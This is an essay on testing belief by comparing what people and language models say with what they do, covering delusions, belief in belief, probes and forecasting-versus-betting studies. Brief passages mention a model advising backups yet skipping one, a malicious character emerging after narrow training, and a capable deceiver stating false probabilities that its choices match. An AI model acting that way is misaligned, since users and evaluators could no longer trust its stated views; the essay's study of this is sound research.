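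According to Van Leeuwen, factual belief guides behaviour in every setting, supplies premises for other thinking, including imagination, and tends to give way when evidence goes against it. Children who pretend that mud is a pie still believe it's mud, so they don't eat it. He says religious credence works more like the pretence than the belief. It guides people in church or at a ritual but often has little influence elsewhere. Evidence doesn't easily remove it, although a religious authority may be able to change it.

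In a fishing village in Madagascar, Rita Astuti and Paul Harris asked people whether a dead man could still do things such as remember his wife's name. They told some people about a man who had died in hospital and others about a man whose family were tending his tomb. People who heard the tomb story said that more of the man's abilities had survived. In 2010, Deepak Malhotra found that setting had a similar effect on conduct. He sent appeals to people bidding in online charity auctions, and religious people responded more than others did, but only on Sundays.

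Neil Levy replied in "Religious Beliefs Are Factual Beliefs" (2017) that ordinary beliefs depend on the setting in the same way. Students who can solve a physics problem in an exam often go back to older ideas about motion when predicting where a dropped ball will land. It would be strange to say that they had only "physics credence". Levy thinks that religious and scientific claims can both be hard to apply because they don't come naturally, and that context affects which beliefs people use, whatever those beliefs are about.

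The physics students also show how the disagreement might be tested. If a student knows the right principle but didn't think of it, pointing out that the ball question is really an exam problem should improve her answer. Similarly, if someone believes as a plain fact that prayer cures infections, reminding him of this at the pharmacy should make him weigh prayer against antibiotics. If he still sincerely professes the claim but thinks the reminder is irrelevant, his attitude looks more like Van Leeuwen's religious credence. But he may also believe that God heals through medicine, in which case buying the antibiotics is consistent with his religion. And some parents have refused medical treatment for a dying child on religious grounds, so at least some people treat such claims as facts. Because the same words can express either attitude, an observer has to judge each person separately.

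### The dragon in the garage

In *Breaking the Spell* (2006), Daniel Dennett describes another possibility, which he calls belief in belief. Many people think that believing in God is good and that everyone should encourage it. A person can think this without believing in God, just as someone can think confidence is useful in an interview without having any.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, explains the idea in his essay "Belief in Belief" (2007) with a story adapted from the astronomer Carl Sagan. A man says there is a dragon in his garage. When his neighbour asks to see it, he says it's invisible. When she offers to listen for its breathing, he says it makes no sound, and when she offers to throw flour in the air to show its outline, he says flour passes through it. Yudkowsky points out that the man knows in advance which results he will have to explain away, so he must expect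 everything in the garage to happen as if there were no dragon. Yet he needn't be lying, because he may think it's good to believe in the dragon and believe that he does.

The man's expectations before anyone does the test help reveal what he believes. A man who simply believed in a dragon might fetch the flour himself, and he would be surprised when it settled on the floor without outlining a dragon. These expectations distinguish belief in belief from forgetting and weakness of will. A forgetful man would have to be reminded of the dragon, and a weak-willed man might be too frightened to open the door.

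The argument doesn't work against some claims that make no difference to what we observe. Someone could believe from the beginning in an undetectable dragon, and he too would expect the flour to settle on the floor. But the man in the story began by talking about a dragon, which would normally be visible, and gave up its usual properties one at a time as each was about to be tested. That gives us fair reason to doubt that he believes what he first said. It is much harder to find out whether he believes in the undetectable dragon.

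### Patients who don't look for their wives

Some psychiatric patients claim things that ought to change their lives and then carry on much as before. A man with the Capgras delusion says an impostor has replaced his wife, yet he may go on living with the impostor and show little interest in where his wife has gone. The psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler remarked in 1911 that none of his patients who called themselves generals had tried to act according to their rank.

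Other patients do act on their delusions, so inaction isn't part of delusion in general. Some with the Capgras delusion have attacked the supposed impostor. In a 2007 study, Daniel Freeman and colleagues interviewed 100 patients with persecutory delusions and found that 96 had done something in the previous month to protect themselves from the imagined threat, such as staying indoors.

Philosophers disagree about whether the patients who don't act believe what they say. *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief* (Tumulty, 2011) describes Gregory Currie's view that the patient only imagines that his wife is an impostor but mistakes this for believing it, so his false belief is about his own mind rather than his wife. This view explains why he doesn't call the police and why evidence doesn't change his mind, since people don't usually stop imagining something just because it isn't true.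 It explains less well why some patients attack someone.

Others think the delusion is a belief with an unusual cause. The patient recognises his wife's face but no longer feels the warmth that normally comes with it, and he takes this as evidence that she is someone else. On this view, the experience is so vivid that other people's arguments can't outweigh it.

Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie use Schwitzgebel's dispositional account to defend the view that delusions are beliefs. They suggest that many patients don't act on their delusions because they know they could end up in a psychiatric hospital. Tumulty accepts that this would excuse them, just as a friend's presence excuses you for not mentioning the surprise party you are planning for her. But she distinguishes such an excuse from an explanation of why someone no longer has the disposition. She imagines a man who took a vow of silence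 twenty years ago. By now he has lost the tendency to say what he believes, so the vow is no longer holding back an urge to speak.

We can test whether a patient lacks the disposition to act on a stated belief, or has it but is held back, by removing the supposed obstacle. If fear of hospital stops a man from searching for his wife, he should search when he can do so safely, for instance by quietly asking her sister whether she has seen her. He should also worry about his wife when he is alone. If he does neither, he probably lacks the disposition, and fear doesn't adequately explain his inaction.

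Tumulty also argues that Bayne and Pacherie can't use Schwitzgebel's account to show, against Currie, that a deluded patient's state is a belief and not an imagining. On that account, once we have listed the patient's dispositions, there is no further fact about what he believes. A dispositionalist could adopt a stricter account that ties belief to what people ordinarily expect of a believer, such as responding to correction. But deluded patients often fail to meet those expectations, so they wouldn't count as believing their delusions.

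### What the mismatch counts against

Suppose a man says that the river will flood his street within five years, and he has just bought a house there. If he has also bought flood insurance and moved the family photographs upstairs, he believes it and wanted the house anyway. If he keeps meaning to buy the insurance and does so the day his neighbour reminds him, he had forgotten. If he has the money and the form in front of him but spends the money on a holiday and is annoyed with himself afterwards, he is weak-willed. In each case, he can believe the flood is coming as firmly as he says.

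Suppose a man says a street will flood but buys a house there anyway. The mismatch counts against his believing it if he mentioned floods only to get a lower price from the seller, and told his brother the street was perfectly safe. It also counts against his believing it if he predicts a flood only among fellow environmental campaigners, and puts the chance at one in ten when he is paid to be accurate. In that second case, he may still believe something milder than he says.

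Suppose a man sincerely tells everyone that he accepts a flood forecast, but he stores his papers in the cellar, lays expensive carpets on the ground floor and is astonished when the water comes in. No single excuse explains all of this behaviour. He is much like Juliet, whose reactions contradict her stated view in many settings. He may endorse the forecast and be able to defend it with good evidence, but his wife, deciding whether to move her piano upstairs, would be wrong to assume that he will have prepared the house.

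## Why is the test harder to apply to a language model?

The test is harder to apply to a language model because we can't assume that there is a belief behind what it says. Suppose a travel assistant built on a language model tells anyone who asks that the city museum is closed on Mondays, but keeps planning Monday morning visits there for people on holiday. If a human travel agent did this, we would wonder whether she was lying, had forgotten, or didn't care about her customers. Those explanations all assume that there is a belief behind what she says, even if she is hiding it.

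### What a model's word is worth

When a person tells you that the museum is closed on Mondays, she has usually learned it somewhere, and she says it because she wants you to know. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that chatbots probably lack the intention to inform, because they seem to have the wrong goals and way of making decisions, and they respond too little to whether they have been understood. Their words can still have meaning, but we can't rely on the chatbot wanting to inform us.

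Her statement is also good evidence because someone who didn't know the opening hours would seldom make it. Such evidence is weaker for a language model because it is trained on human writing. Many museums close on Mondays, so a model may write "closed on Mondays" because the phrase is common, even if it has nothing like a belief about this museum. Suppose a system with the belief would give that answer 98% of the time, and a system that only continues familiar phrases would give it 90% of the time. An observer who initially considers the two equally likely should then raise the probability that the system has the belief from 0.5 to about 0.52.

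Language models are trained on human writing, which includes descriptions of how people act on their beliefs. In novels, guidebooks and online complaints, people who know that a museum is closed go somewhere else. A model could therefore say that a museum is closed and plan an itinerary that avoids it by continuing familiar patterns, so even when its statements and behaviour match, this is weaker evidence of belief than it would be in a person.

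Some critics say that a system trained only to predict text can't have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses the goal of training with how the network achieves it. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, and as a result people track the truth about many things. Tracking the truth might similarly help a network predict text.

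In an experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) discuss in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or describing the board. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activations, to work out whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. The network also played equally well in games that began with a first move the researchers had left out of its training. Chalmers (2025) adds in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that when researchers changed the activations for a black piece into those for a white one, the network made moves that suited the altered board.

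So training on prediction can produce an internal state that tracks the world and guides what a network does, but this doesn't show that the travel assistant has one for the museum's opening hours. A tester can find out more by using facts that no training text contains. She could invent a museum, tell the assistant once that it closes on Thursdays, and ask for a week's itinerary that includes it. If the assistant schedules the visit for another day, it can't be repeating a phrase about that museum from its training text. It may still be relying on the general pattern that people avoid closed museums, but people also learn that pattern partly from others.

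### One process for words and deeds

A person who walks to a closed museum loses an afternoon, but she loses nothing by just saying that it's open. Bain trusted deeds over words for this kind of reason. A language model assistant writes a booking the same way it writes a sentence, and it doesn't obviously lose any more by making a booking than by making a statement.

The same process produces a model's words and choices, so the two can also agree simply because the model's earlier words are part of its input when it makes a choice. If it writes that a museum is closed on Mondays and then plans a holiday, it may fit the plan to that sentence just as it would if the user had typed it.

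People also try to be consistent with what they have just said, and an experimenter can't return them to the state they were in before they answered. With a model, she can copy the conversation and ask for a probability in one copy and a choice in the other, so that neither answer influences the other. Smolin and Wilder (2026) used this method in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

Goldstein and Levinstein don't think acting through text rules out belief. They imagine a person who can act only by producing text, and see no reason why she couldn't have beliefs and desires. She could still move money, cancel a flight or dismiss an employee.

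Post-training is a more serious problem, because it can shape what a model says separately from what it does. Developers might reward a model for careful answers in conversation and for finishing tasks quickly in other exercises. The model might then advise everyone to back up a database before changing it, but change one itself without a backup. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an argument that current post-training methods produce shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. On this view, text prediction, post-training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all influence a model's behaviour, with no clear order of priority among them.

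People can also learn what to say separately from what to do, as Juliet did. So separate training doesn't make the word-deed test useless for models, but a mismatch may be better evidence of how developers trained the model than of whether it is sincere. A model's words and choices may also be more consistent than this suggests. In experiments that the next section describes, Smolin and Wilder found that a single inferred degree of belief predicted much of what the more capable models said and chose about a case.

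### Reworded questions and imaginary money

Models can change their answers when a tester changes only the wording. In one task, Smolin and Wilder gave models a patient's details and asked whether to test for kidney disease. In one version, they told the model to test if the probability of disease was above one third. In another, they said that missing the disease was twice as bad as a needless test. In a third, they presented the decision as a bet that would win two points if the patient had the disease and lose one point if not. All three versions imply the same threshold, as in the earlier example of the doctor.

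The weaker models used systematically different thresholds for the three versions. They often required higher confidence to take the bet, which Smolin and Wilder say could reflect risk aversion. The wording had little effect on the strongest models.

If a weak model gives a 40% chance of disease but turns down the bet, the tester should try the other versions before concluding that the 40% meant nothing. Wolff and Folli found that people's answers aren't perfectly stable either.

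It is harder to give a model something to lose. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that we can promise to pay a model for accurate forecasts, but it can't receive the money, and it might not care about money even if it could. So the bets and scoring rules that make honesty worthwhile for people don't work in the same way. Ramsey's method has a similar problem, because it starts from a person's preferences, and it isn't clear that a model has any.

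One solution is to give the model a goal, such as winning as many points as possible. The tester then doesn't have to guess the goal, as the onlooker did with the skater on the pond. If the model's choice doesn't fit its stated probability, either the probability or the instruction failed to guide the choice. To find out which, the tester can offer the same bet on the bag of red and white balls, as with the man who wouldn't bet on the horse. If the model refuses that too, it probably isn't following the instruction, perhaps because post-training has made it avoid gambling. This method can show whether a model's stated probability guides its choices when it has a goal, but not that the model cares about the goal.

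### What counts as a model's action?

Ryle counted saying that the ice is thin as part of believing it, so a model's answer to a question is a kind of action. But a tester can't check an answer against itself, so she needs a second question whose answer depends on the first. If an assistant says that a museum is closed on Monday, she can ask, "Where can I take my children on Monday?" If it suggests the museum, its claim about the opening hours didn't affect its second answer.

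The tester can also describe a situation and ask the model to choose. She might tell it that it is a guide with forty pensioners on a bus and must take them either to the museum or to the castle. This takes little effort and lets her set the payoffs, but the situation is invented, so the model may choose what a guide in a story would choose, or what examiners usually reward.

A tool call is closer to an ordinary action. When the assistant books a museum visit, it charges the customer's card. How the assistant responds to the result is further evidence of what it believes. Suppose it says that the museum is closed on Mondays, then finds that the museum's website lists no tickets for Monday. If it starts looking for a fault in the website, it isn't treating the museum as closed.

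A language model may make the same choice whether or not its tool calls have real effects. A tester can connect the assistant to a simulated booking system that returns exactly the same text as the real one. Given the same input, the model will produce the same output, apart from random variation. A simulated booking is therefore as good a test as a real one, unless something in the text reveals that it is simulated.

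In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein wrote that models didn't plan for the long term and had no robust way to change the world. That no longer describes how people use them. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that divide a large job into smaller ones, write and debug code across many files, run tests and try again when a plan fails. These agents often write out a list of steps and follow it. Some models also control robots. Google's PaLM-E could move a robotic arm to pick out a bag of crisps from other objects on a counter.

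Language models now act as well as talk, for example as coding agents, but acting isn't enough to show that they have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that, on many dispositional accounts, we have to look at everything an agent is disposed to do and ask whether it behaves like something that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that coding agents clearly meet this standard. One reason is the patchwork of influences on their behaviour. Another is that users set the agents' goals, so the desires we attribute to them depend on someone else's instructions. This second reason matters little for the word-deed test, which needs a known goal, whatever its source.

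A language model agent starts each session with no memory of the last one, so when we compare words and actions from different sessions, it is harder to say whose they are. The agent could still have beliefs that last for one session, just as someone with severe memory loss can believe for ten minutes that the kettle is on.

### Who would the believer be?

The person who answered LaPiere's letter may not have been the one at the desk. Similarly, if the travel assistant says in one conversation that the museum is closed on Mondays and books a Monday visit in another, the statement and the booking may not come from the same entity. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses several candidates for the entity that would have the belief.

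Chalmers rejects the trained network, the obvious candidate for what holds a language model's beliefs, partly because it stays the same while a conversation changes. If a user tells the assistant that the museum now opens on Mondays, the assistant may plan accordingly for the rest of that conversation, but the network has not changed. The network also behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs fits all of them.

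The computer running the network is an even less promising candidate. A company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can handle many conversations at once.

Another candidate is the network as it runs in one conversation, which Beckmann and Butlin call a virtual instance. This avoids both problems, but a company may switch networks partway through the conversation, for instance to answer a difficult question. Chalmers therefore prefers the whole thread of the conversation, including any changes of network. In the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he says that the systems we talk to have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires".

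The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing in a conversation lasts long enough to have a mind. In his view, only the transcript and the similarity of the network connect one step to the next, so the character who seems to persist is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more information passes between steps. For each piece of text, the network stores lists of numbers that later steps can look up. When the model Llama 3 70B predicts the next piece of text after the first hundred, it draws on 64,000 links to earlier text, each carrying 128 numbers. Birch could answer that the stored numbers add nothing new, because the same network would calculate them again from the transcript. Even if a lot of information passes between steps, it may not include a belief about the museum.

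Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's stated probabilities depend on the particular conversation. They asked two models to reason about cases such as whether a player in a game of Werewolf was the werewolf. Each model reasoned about the same case five separate times without having to give a probability. Smolin and Wilder then asked for the probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict choices that followed another, but usually less well than answers that followed the same reasoning as the choice.

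This suggests that the best candidate for the believer depends on the claim. If a model gives the same fact in every conversation, such as the capital of France, it may be reasonable to say that the network believes it. For a judgement that the model works out during a conversation, that single conversation is a better candidate. If a tester takes the probability from one conversation and the choice from another, some mismatches will only be differences between the two conversations.

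The believer might also be the character that the model plays. Murray Shanahan's *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes a network as a simulator that can produce many characters, or "simulacra". The network doesn't have to settle on one at the start, because several can fit the conversation until more text narrows them down. If a user asks for a ghost story, a model may write the part of a caretaker who says the museum opens every night at midnight. We can say the caretaker believes this, as we would of someone in a novel, without saying that the network believes it.

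Shanahan argues that we can use everyday words such as "believes" fairly safely if we think of a model's behaviour as role-play. On this account, the helpful travel assistant is also a character. We learn from its statement about the museum what the character would say, and a sensible booking may show only that the model is playing the part consistently.

Beckmann and Butlin think that some of the characters a model plays may correspond to something lasting in its network. Post-training makes one character, the helpful assistant, the model's default. Training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can also bring out a malicious character in unrelated conversations. So they take seriously two further candidates, the character within one conversation and the character that a model plays across many.

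Other philosophers disagree about whether a character can have beliefs at all. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends realism about characters, arguing that we can make sense of them as having minds, with beliefs that continue through a conversation. *Fictionalism about Personas* argues that the characters are fictions the model generates, and that realists can't explain how training would give them mental states.

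A tester doesn't have to settle this dispute, but she does have to compare statements and choices that the model makes while playing the same role. If she asks about the opening hours while the model is playing a careful guide, then tells it to play a careless one before it makes the booking, she learns very little from a mismatch between the answer and the booking. Whether behaviour can show that a model believes something and isn't just playing a part is a separate question.

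### Belief with an asterisk

Shanahan is cautious about the word "belief" even for a chatbot that always plays the same character. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that he is asking when the word is appropriate, not making a claim about what models really are. He thinks it is misleading for a bare network, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. A chatbot does do something, and it is natural to say that ChatGPT "thinks" you wrote a paper you didn't write. But it can't look to check if you ask it whether a nearby pot is full of water.

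According to Shanahan, the word "belief" properly applies to creatures that find things out and then change what they say and do. It therefore needs fewer caveats when a system can take in images, retrieve web pages or run code, and fewer still when it controls a robot. The travel assistant can look up the museum's opening hours, so the word needs fewer caveats for it than for a model that can't look anything up. But if what it finds never changes its bookings, it lacks the connection between finding things out and acting on them that Shanahan cares about.

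Schwitzgebel proposes a new word instead. In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel applies his dispositional account to machines. On that account, full belief also involves conscious experiences, such as surprise, and he expects researchers to disagree for a long time about whether any machine has them. So he defines "belief*", which requires the right dispositions to behave, along with cognitive dispositions that we can ultimately describe in terms of behaviour, but doesn't require consciousness. A language model believes* a claim if it meets roughly these conditions:

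1. It consistently states the claim, or something to the same effect, when someone asks about it directly.
2. It often states the claim when the claim is relevant to something else it is writing.
3. It rarely denies the claim, says that it doesn't know, or denies something that plainly follows from the claim.
4. It commonly draws obvious conclusions from the claim and its other beliefs* when they matter to what it is writing, or at least becomes readier to state them.
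5. It keeps these dispositions fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against the claim.

The conditions are vague, like the standards for calling someone an extravert, and Schwitzgebel thinks they should be. The travel assistant meets the first condition, since it gives the right answer whenever anyone asks. It fails the second and fourth, because the museum's closing day is relevant to every Monday itinerary and the assistant never mentions it or plans around it. By recommending Monday visits, it also implicitly denies what follows from its own statement. So it doesn't believe*, or only partly believes*, that the museum is closed on Mondays. But Schwitzgebel thinks a description only has to be good enough for its purpose, so someone who wants help with a museum quiz could reasonably say that the assistant knows the answer.

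He thought that the models of early 2025 generally failed these conditions. In March of that year, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first answered iron, then concluded in the same reply that the answer was cobalt, which is correct. Models of that generation were much more consistent about common knowledge, such as Paris being the capital of France. Developers have since released far more capable models, so the range of facts on which models are consistent has probably grown.

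All five conditions concern what a model writes. For a robot, Schwitzgebel also considers how it moves. He imagines a nursing robot that leaves some pills in a drawer, and someone moves them while it is away. If the robot returns to the drawer when the pills are due, tells people that they should be there and then starts searching, it's natural to say that it believed they were in the drawer. Agents that make tool calls should meet a similar standard. If the travel assistant mentioned the closing day in every itinerary but still bought tickets for Monday, it would nearly satisfy the five conditions, even though its customers would be unable to get in.

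### Looking inside the network

Others think we should look for the belief inside the network. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have internal representations of the world and whether they have robust dispositions to act. They think there is strong evidence for the representations, but that the dispositions are still an open question. If a probe showed that the travel assistant's network encodes the museum's closing day, on their view this could be a genuine representation without being a belief. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, so we would also need to find a goal that the assistant's behaviour would serve if the museum were closed on Mondays, and booking tickets for a closed museum serves no obvious goal.

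Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in models, so they propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

The first requirement is accuracy. What researchers read from the representation should mostly be true on subjects where we expect the model to be right. A model's true beliefs are supposed to help explain why it performs well, and a representation that was usually wrong couldn't do that. But accuracy isn't enough, because on a list of well-known facts, a representation of which sentences are easy to verify online would pick out the same sentences as a representation of which are true.

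Coherence requires the representation to give consistent results for related sentences. If it marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not the capital of France" as false. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested a probe that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. Its accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not", so it was apparently detecting something other than truth.

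Uniformity means that the same method of reading the representation should work across subjects, so that one developed on cities also works on plants or arithmetic. This condition is partly for the researchers' benefit, because a network might track truth differently for each subject, and researchers would then struggle to read its beliefs on a new one.

The last condition, use, is that when the model works out what to write, it should use the representation as a believer uses a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with a model that recommends taking an umbrella on a rainy day. Researchers could change the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it marks the sentence as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, this is evidence that the state was guiding its advice.

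The same method could show what is wrong with the travel assistant. Researchers could change the internal state for "the museum is closed on Mondays" from true to false. If the assistant then says the museum is open on Mondays but its bookings stay the same, the state was guiding only its answers. The state would then satisfy the use condition only to a small degree, however accurate it was. If neither the answer nor the bookings change, the researchers have probably found the wrong state.

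Chalmers avoids part of the argument over the word "belief" by speaking of generalised attitudes, which needn't belong to a mind. Even a thermostat can represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have the goal of 70. He also distinguishes attitudes stored in a network's weights, the numbers fixed by training, from those active in its current calculations. The travel assistant may have the museum's closing day stored but inactive while it plans a holiday, just as Ben has the news about the bridge stored while he drives towards it. If so, adding "check the opening days" to the request should improve the itinerary. The explanation fails if the assistant repeats the opening days correctly and still books Monday.

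According to Chalmers, theories of what an internal state represents mostly appeal to the information it carries, how the system uses it, or both. A state that is active only when a museum is closed carries information about closures, even if it never affects a booking. Chalmers doesn't expect either information or use to give a complete theory.

He also describes an experiment showing that a network can use a claim in some ways and not in others. Researchers altered a model called GPT-J so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome if they wanted to see the tower, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

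## Do models decide by the probabilities they state?

Few outsiders can alter the internal state of a commercial model, as researchers did with GPT-J and the Eiffel Tower. But anyone who can send a model questions can ask it for a probability and for a choice that ought to depend on that probability, then compare the two. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026. One found that models often bet against their own forecasts. Another found that a single number predicts most of a strong model's answers and choices about a case, which conflicts with the first finding less than it seems to.

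### Betting against a forecast

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 366 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. All the questions opened after the models' training data ended. Each model gave its own probability of Yes. For the bet, it also received a market probability and $100 of imaginary money, with instructions to form its own estimate and bet accordingly.

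If the market price implies a 45% chance of Yes, a model that thinks the chance is 60% should bet on Yes, and one that thinks it is 30% should bet on No. Picking the side takes only one comparison, though deciding how much to bet is harder. No model picked the side that fitted its own forecast more than 79% of the time in any version of the experiment, and choosing at random would have done so about 50% of the time. Pal and colleagues report that strong models such as GPT-4o picked the wrong side most of the time.

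When the researchers offered the models bets on a fair coin at a market price of 25% or 75% for heads, six of the seven always picked the right side, so the models weren't simply bad at betting. GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models also bet exactly the right amount. Only Gemma 2 9B, a small model, sometimes picked the wrong side.

One possible explanation is that each model formed a new estimate when it bet, as instructed, and that this estimate differed from its first. Seeing the market price can't by itself explain why a model would bet against its first estimate, because a model that starts at 60% and moves part of the way towards a market price of 45% should still bet on Yes. Random variation doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either, because the directions of each model's bets under two different goals had a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90. The models apparently had some fairly stable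 basis for betting other than the forecast they had given.

Some of the mismatches may come from how the researchers measured the forecasts. In one method, they told the model to answer only T or F, and took the probability it assigned to writing T as its confidence. But a model that thinks an event is 60% likely might write T almost every time, since T is the better answer. If the market price were 75%, the model should bet on No, and the researchers would count that bet as inconsistent with a confidence of nearly 100%. This measurement problem can't explain the mismatches with probabilities that models stated in words, which were also common. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that better measures of confidence might remove some of the inconsistency.

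### What a choice reveals and a number leaves out

To call a bet wrong, the researchers had to assume that the model was pursuing the goal they gave it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to compare stated probabilities with choices without knowing the model's goal. It proposes two conditions that a stated probability must meet to count as the belief behind a choice.

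The first is that the probability must contain all the information about the outcome that the choice reveals. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and orders a test for 100 of them. Of those 100, 45 turn out to be ill, compared with 15 of the other 100. The model's probability is right on average, since 60 of the 200 patients are ill. But if the model had no information beyond that 30%, it couldn't have picked out the patients who were more likely to be ill, so its choices drew on information that the probability left out.

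In symbols, if p is the stated probability and a is the choice, the condition is that P(ill | p, a) = P(ill | p). Once we know the stated probability, learning the choice shouldn't change our estimate of the chance that the patient is ill. In the example, learning that the model ordered a test raises that chance from 30% to 45%.

There may be simpler explanations for this mismatch than that the model knows more than it says. Its considered view might be 40% for one patient and 20% for another, and it might give a rough answer of 30% for both, which would be an imprecise report of the belief that guides its choices. Or the model might order tests for older patients out of habit, without any view about whether they are more likely to be ill. If older patients are in fact ill more often, its choices would still give information that its stated probability doesn't. Yamin and colleagues accept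 that nobody can tell such a habit from a belief by watching the choices, and they count the habit as part of the belief.

An agent that answers and acts at random would pass this first test. If it assigns patients random probabilities of illness and flips a coin to decide whom to test, its choices contain no information about who is ill, so they can't contain any that is missing from its stated probabilities.

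The second condition is meant to rule out agents of this kind. As the stated probability of illness rises, choices must shift in order towards the actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. With only two options, this means the share of patients tested should rise with the stated probability. The random agent tests the same share at 10% as at 90%, so it fails. The condition doesn't set a probability at which a model should start testing, so a cautious model and a bold one can both meet it. This avoids the identification problem that arose with the two farmers, because the tester doesn't have to work out how much weight the model gives to missing a disease.

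Yamin and colleagues tested both conditions on four medical tasks, each with 200 patients and five repetitions per patient. Two tasks used real records of heart disease and diabetes, and two used cases generated from an expert's statistical models of fever and crying in children. In one conversation, the AI model estimated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

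All the models failed the first condition on every task, even after the researchers corrected for stated probabilities that were generally too high or too low. To measure how much information the stated probabilities left out, the researchers predicted who was ill from the probability alone, then from the probability and the choice together. The table gives the average reduction in squared error from adding the choice. The last column gives the number of tasks in which choices clearly shifted in order as the stated probability rose.

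| Model | Improvement from adding the choice | Tasks with a clear shift in choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

For DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average improvement is too uncertain to rule out zero. The improvement also varied widely between tasks. Adding the choice improved predictions by 10% to 22% for the heart patients, depending on the model. For the diabetes patients, it improved them by about 30% for Llama and by less than 1% for the other models. Only Llama's choices clearly moved in the wrong direction as its stated probability rose, and this happened on the fever task. In the remaining cases, the choices may have stayed level over part of the range.

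For the strongest of these models, a stated probability was an incomplete but fairly good summary of what its diagnoses revealed. The researchers prove that if a model meets both conditions, an observer who sees only its stated probabilities and choices can't distinguish it from a more or less rational agent who really holds those beliefs. They caution that meeting the conditions is closer to failing to refute the stated belief than to confirming it. A capable deceiver could state a false probability and make every choice fit it.

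### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder treat a model's stated probability as one imperfect measurement of a belief that its other answers also reflect, so several answers together can show the belief quite well. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. The domains were screening patients for kidney disease; playing Werewolf, a party game in which players with hidden roles try to work out who is a werewolf; and predicting which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

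Three of the 16 questions asked how likely something was, for example that a certain player was a werewolf. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these was a plain choice, such as whether to vote the player out. The other 12 were threshold, error-cost and betting versions, like those in the earlier kidney example, with thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and a third.

Smolin and Wilder assume that a single number between 0 and 1, which they call z, lies behind all the answers to one case. The probability that the model states varies around z. For a yes-or-no decision, their equation is

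logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z),

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. In words, the log odds that the model says yes rise in a straight line with the log odds of its inferred belief. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) is −α/β, so this gives its threshold. The size of β shows how sharply its choices change around that threshold.

If the threshold is a third (odds of 1 to 2) and the model's inferred belief is 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1), the odds for the belief are twice those at the threshold. If β is 1, the odds that the model says yes are 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If β is 4, they are 2⁴ to 1, or 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. The higher β is, the closer the model comes to always saying yes when its belief is above the threshold and no when it is below.

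Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation on some cases and tested it on others. For each new case, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions to predict the answers about likelihood. They measured how often the predictions correctly ordered two cases that the model had answered differently, so guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower, because their choices rose only loosely with the inferred belief. Adding a second hidden number hardly improved the predictions for any model.

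A flexible enough equation can fit almost any behaviour after the fact, so the researchers ran a harder test by predicting answers to kinds of question that the equation was not fitted on. They fitted it on two of the three ways of wording a decision and predicted choices under the third, using only the threshold that the new wording implied. They also fitted it on two domains and predicted choices in the third. The predictions were nearly as good as before for the strongest models, even when both the wording and the domain were new, but much worse for weaker models.

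For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive success above chance that all the other answers together gave. This is far from what Pal and colleagues found, probably in part because Smolin and Wilder tested stronger models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, which came out well after GPT-4o. The two teams also judged consistency differently. Suppose a model says that an event has a 60% chance but turns down a bet that would win two points or lose one. Pal and colleagues would count this as acting against its forecast. Smolin and Wilder would call its behaviour predictable if it turned down similar bets whenever its belief was below 70%, because they could fit a high threshold for bets. The tests on new wordings leave less room for such fitting, which makes the strong models' success there more impressive.

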